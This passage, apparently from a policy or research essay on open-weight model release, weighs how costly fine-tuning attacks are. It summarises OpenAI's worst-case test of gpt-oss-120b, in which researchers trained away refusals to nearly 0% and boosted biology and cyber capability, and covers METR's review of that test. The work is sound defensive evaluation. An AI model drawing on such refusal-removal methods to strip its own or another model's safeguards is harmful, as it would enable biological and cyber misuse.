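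Larger models should cost more to attack, but nobody knows how much more. Each training step on a conventional model with 700 billion weights takes about 100 times as much computation as on one with 7 billion. If the attacker needed the same number of steps, the cost would rise to between \$5,000 and \$20,000. But larger models often learn more from each example, so the attacker might need fewer steps. The TAR, PATCHER and CTRAP papers tested their defences on models with 9 billion weights or fewer, which is too small a range to settle the question. Kuo and colleagues found that, for their attack without fine-tuning, the number of variants an attacker needs to try does not grow with model size, at least from 1 billion to 8 billion weights.

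Attacks also become less expensive after a model's release. Epoch AI has estimated that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year. If that continues, an attack that costs \$10,000 at release will cost about \$3,600 three years later. To keep the cost above \$10,000 for that long, the defence would have to raise it to about \$27,000 at release, or more if fine-tuning methods improve. Delaying attacks might still be worthwhile if it gave other people time to prepare, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities.

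### Simulating the attack before deciding to release

The developer, as leader, can also decline to commit. It can run the strongest attack it can devise on a finished model and keep the weights private if the attack succeeds. OpenAI did a version of this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b.

Before releasing a model, most developers had tested whether it refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tested what an attacker could turn the model into. They played an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools, which reward a model for successful answers.

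They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity, using hacking competitions. They mainly compared it with OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model at the "High" level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

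The attacked model improved substantially in biology. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Cybersecurity training made little difference. The model's failures there came mostly from poor planning and tool use, and without hints it completed none of the attacks on simulated networks. According to OpenAI, its internal safety advisory group concluded that the attacked model had not reached the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release.

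Testing a model with simulated attacks avoids several weaknesses of training against them. Training with TAR required simulating hundreds of attacks and estimating how each one depended on the released weights. A release test needs only the finished model and a few attacks, so the developer can run them at full length. The test requires no gradient through the attack, and the developer can judge the model by its worst result instead of its average. A developer who required a worst-case safety of 0.6 would release neither model A nor model B.

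The test still covers only the attacks that the developer tries, so its result can be too reassuring. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple. They also did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR counts eight. METR judged that OpenAI had followed five of the six most urgent recommendations but not the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came. METR could recommend only work that OpenAI could finish within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the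 weights was a good idea. OpenAI had the right to approve the published review and asked for one change, which METR says did not affect its conclusions.

It is also hard to decide what to compare the model with. Wallace and colleagues gave considerable weight to how much gpt-oss would add to the danger from existing open-weight models, and judged the addition to be small. If every developer reasoned this way, a series of releases could add up to a large increase in risk. For example, if a rule allowed each release to raise a danger score by up to 5 points, ten releases that each raised it by 3 would all pass, and the score would rise by 30. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

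Withholding a model hurts the researchers and businesses that would have used it, and it achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable one. But a developer that withholds a model can still release it later, while an open release can't be undone, as Tse and colleagues note. This is a reason to wait when a test's result is uncertain. Casper and colleagues suggest giving partial access before a full release, which lets a developer see unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

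A release test can't make a dangerous model safe to publish. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace. Developers would then have to withhold those models or find safeguards that last. Wallace and colleagues name TAR and self-destructing models among the approaches to such safeguards that need further development.
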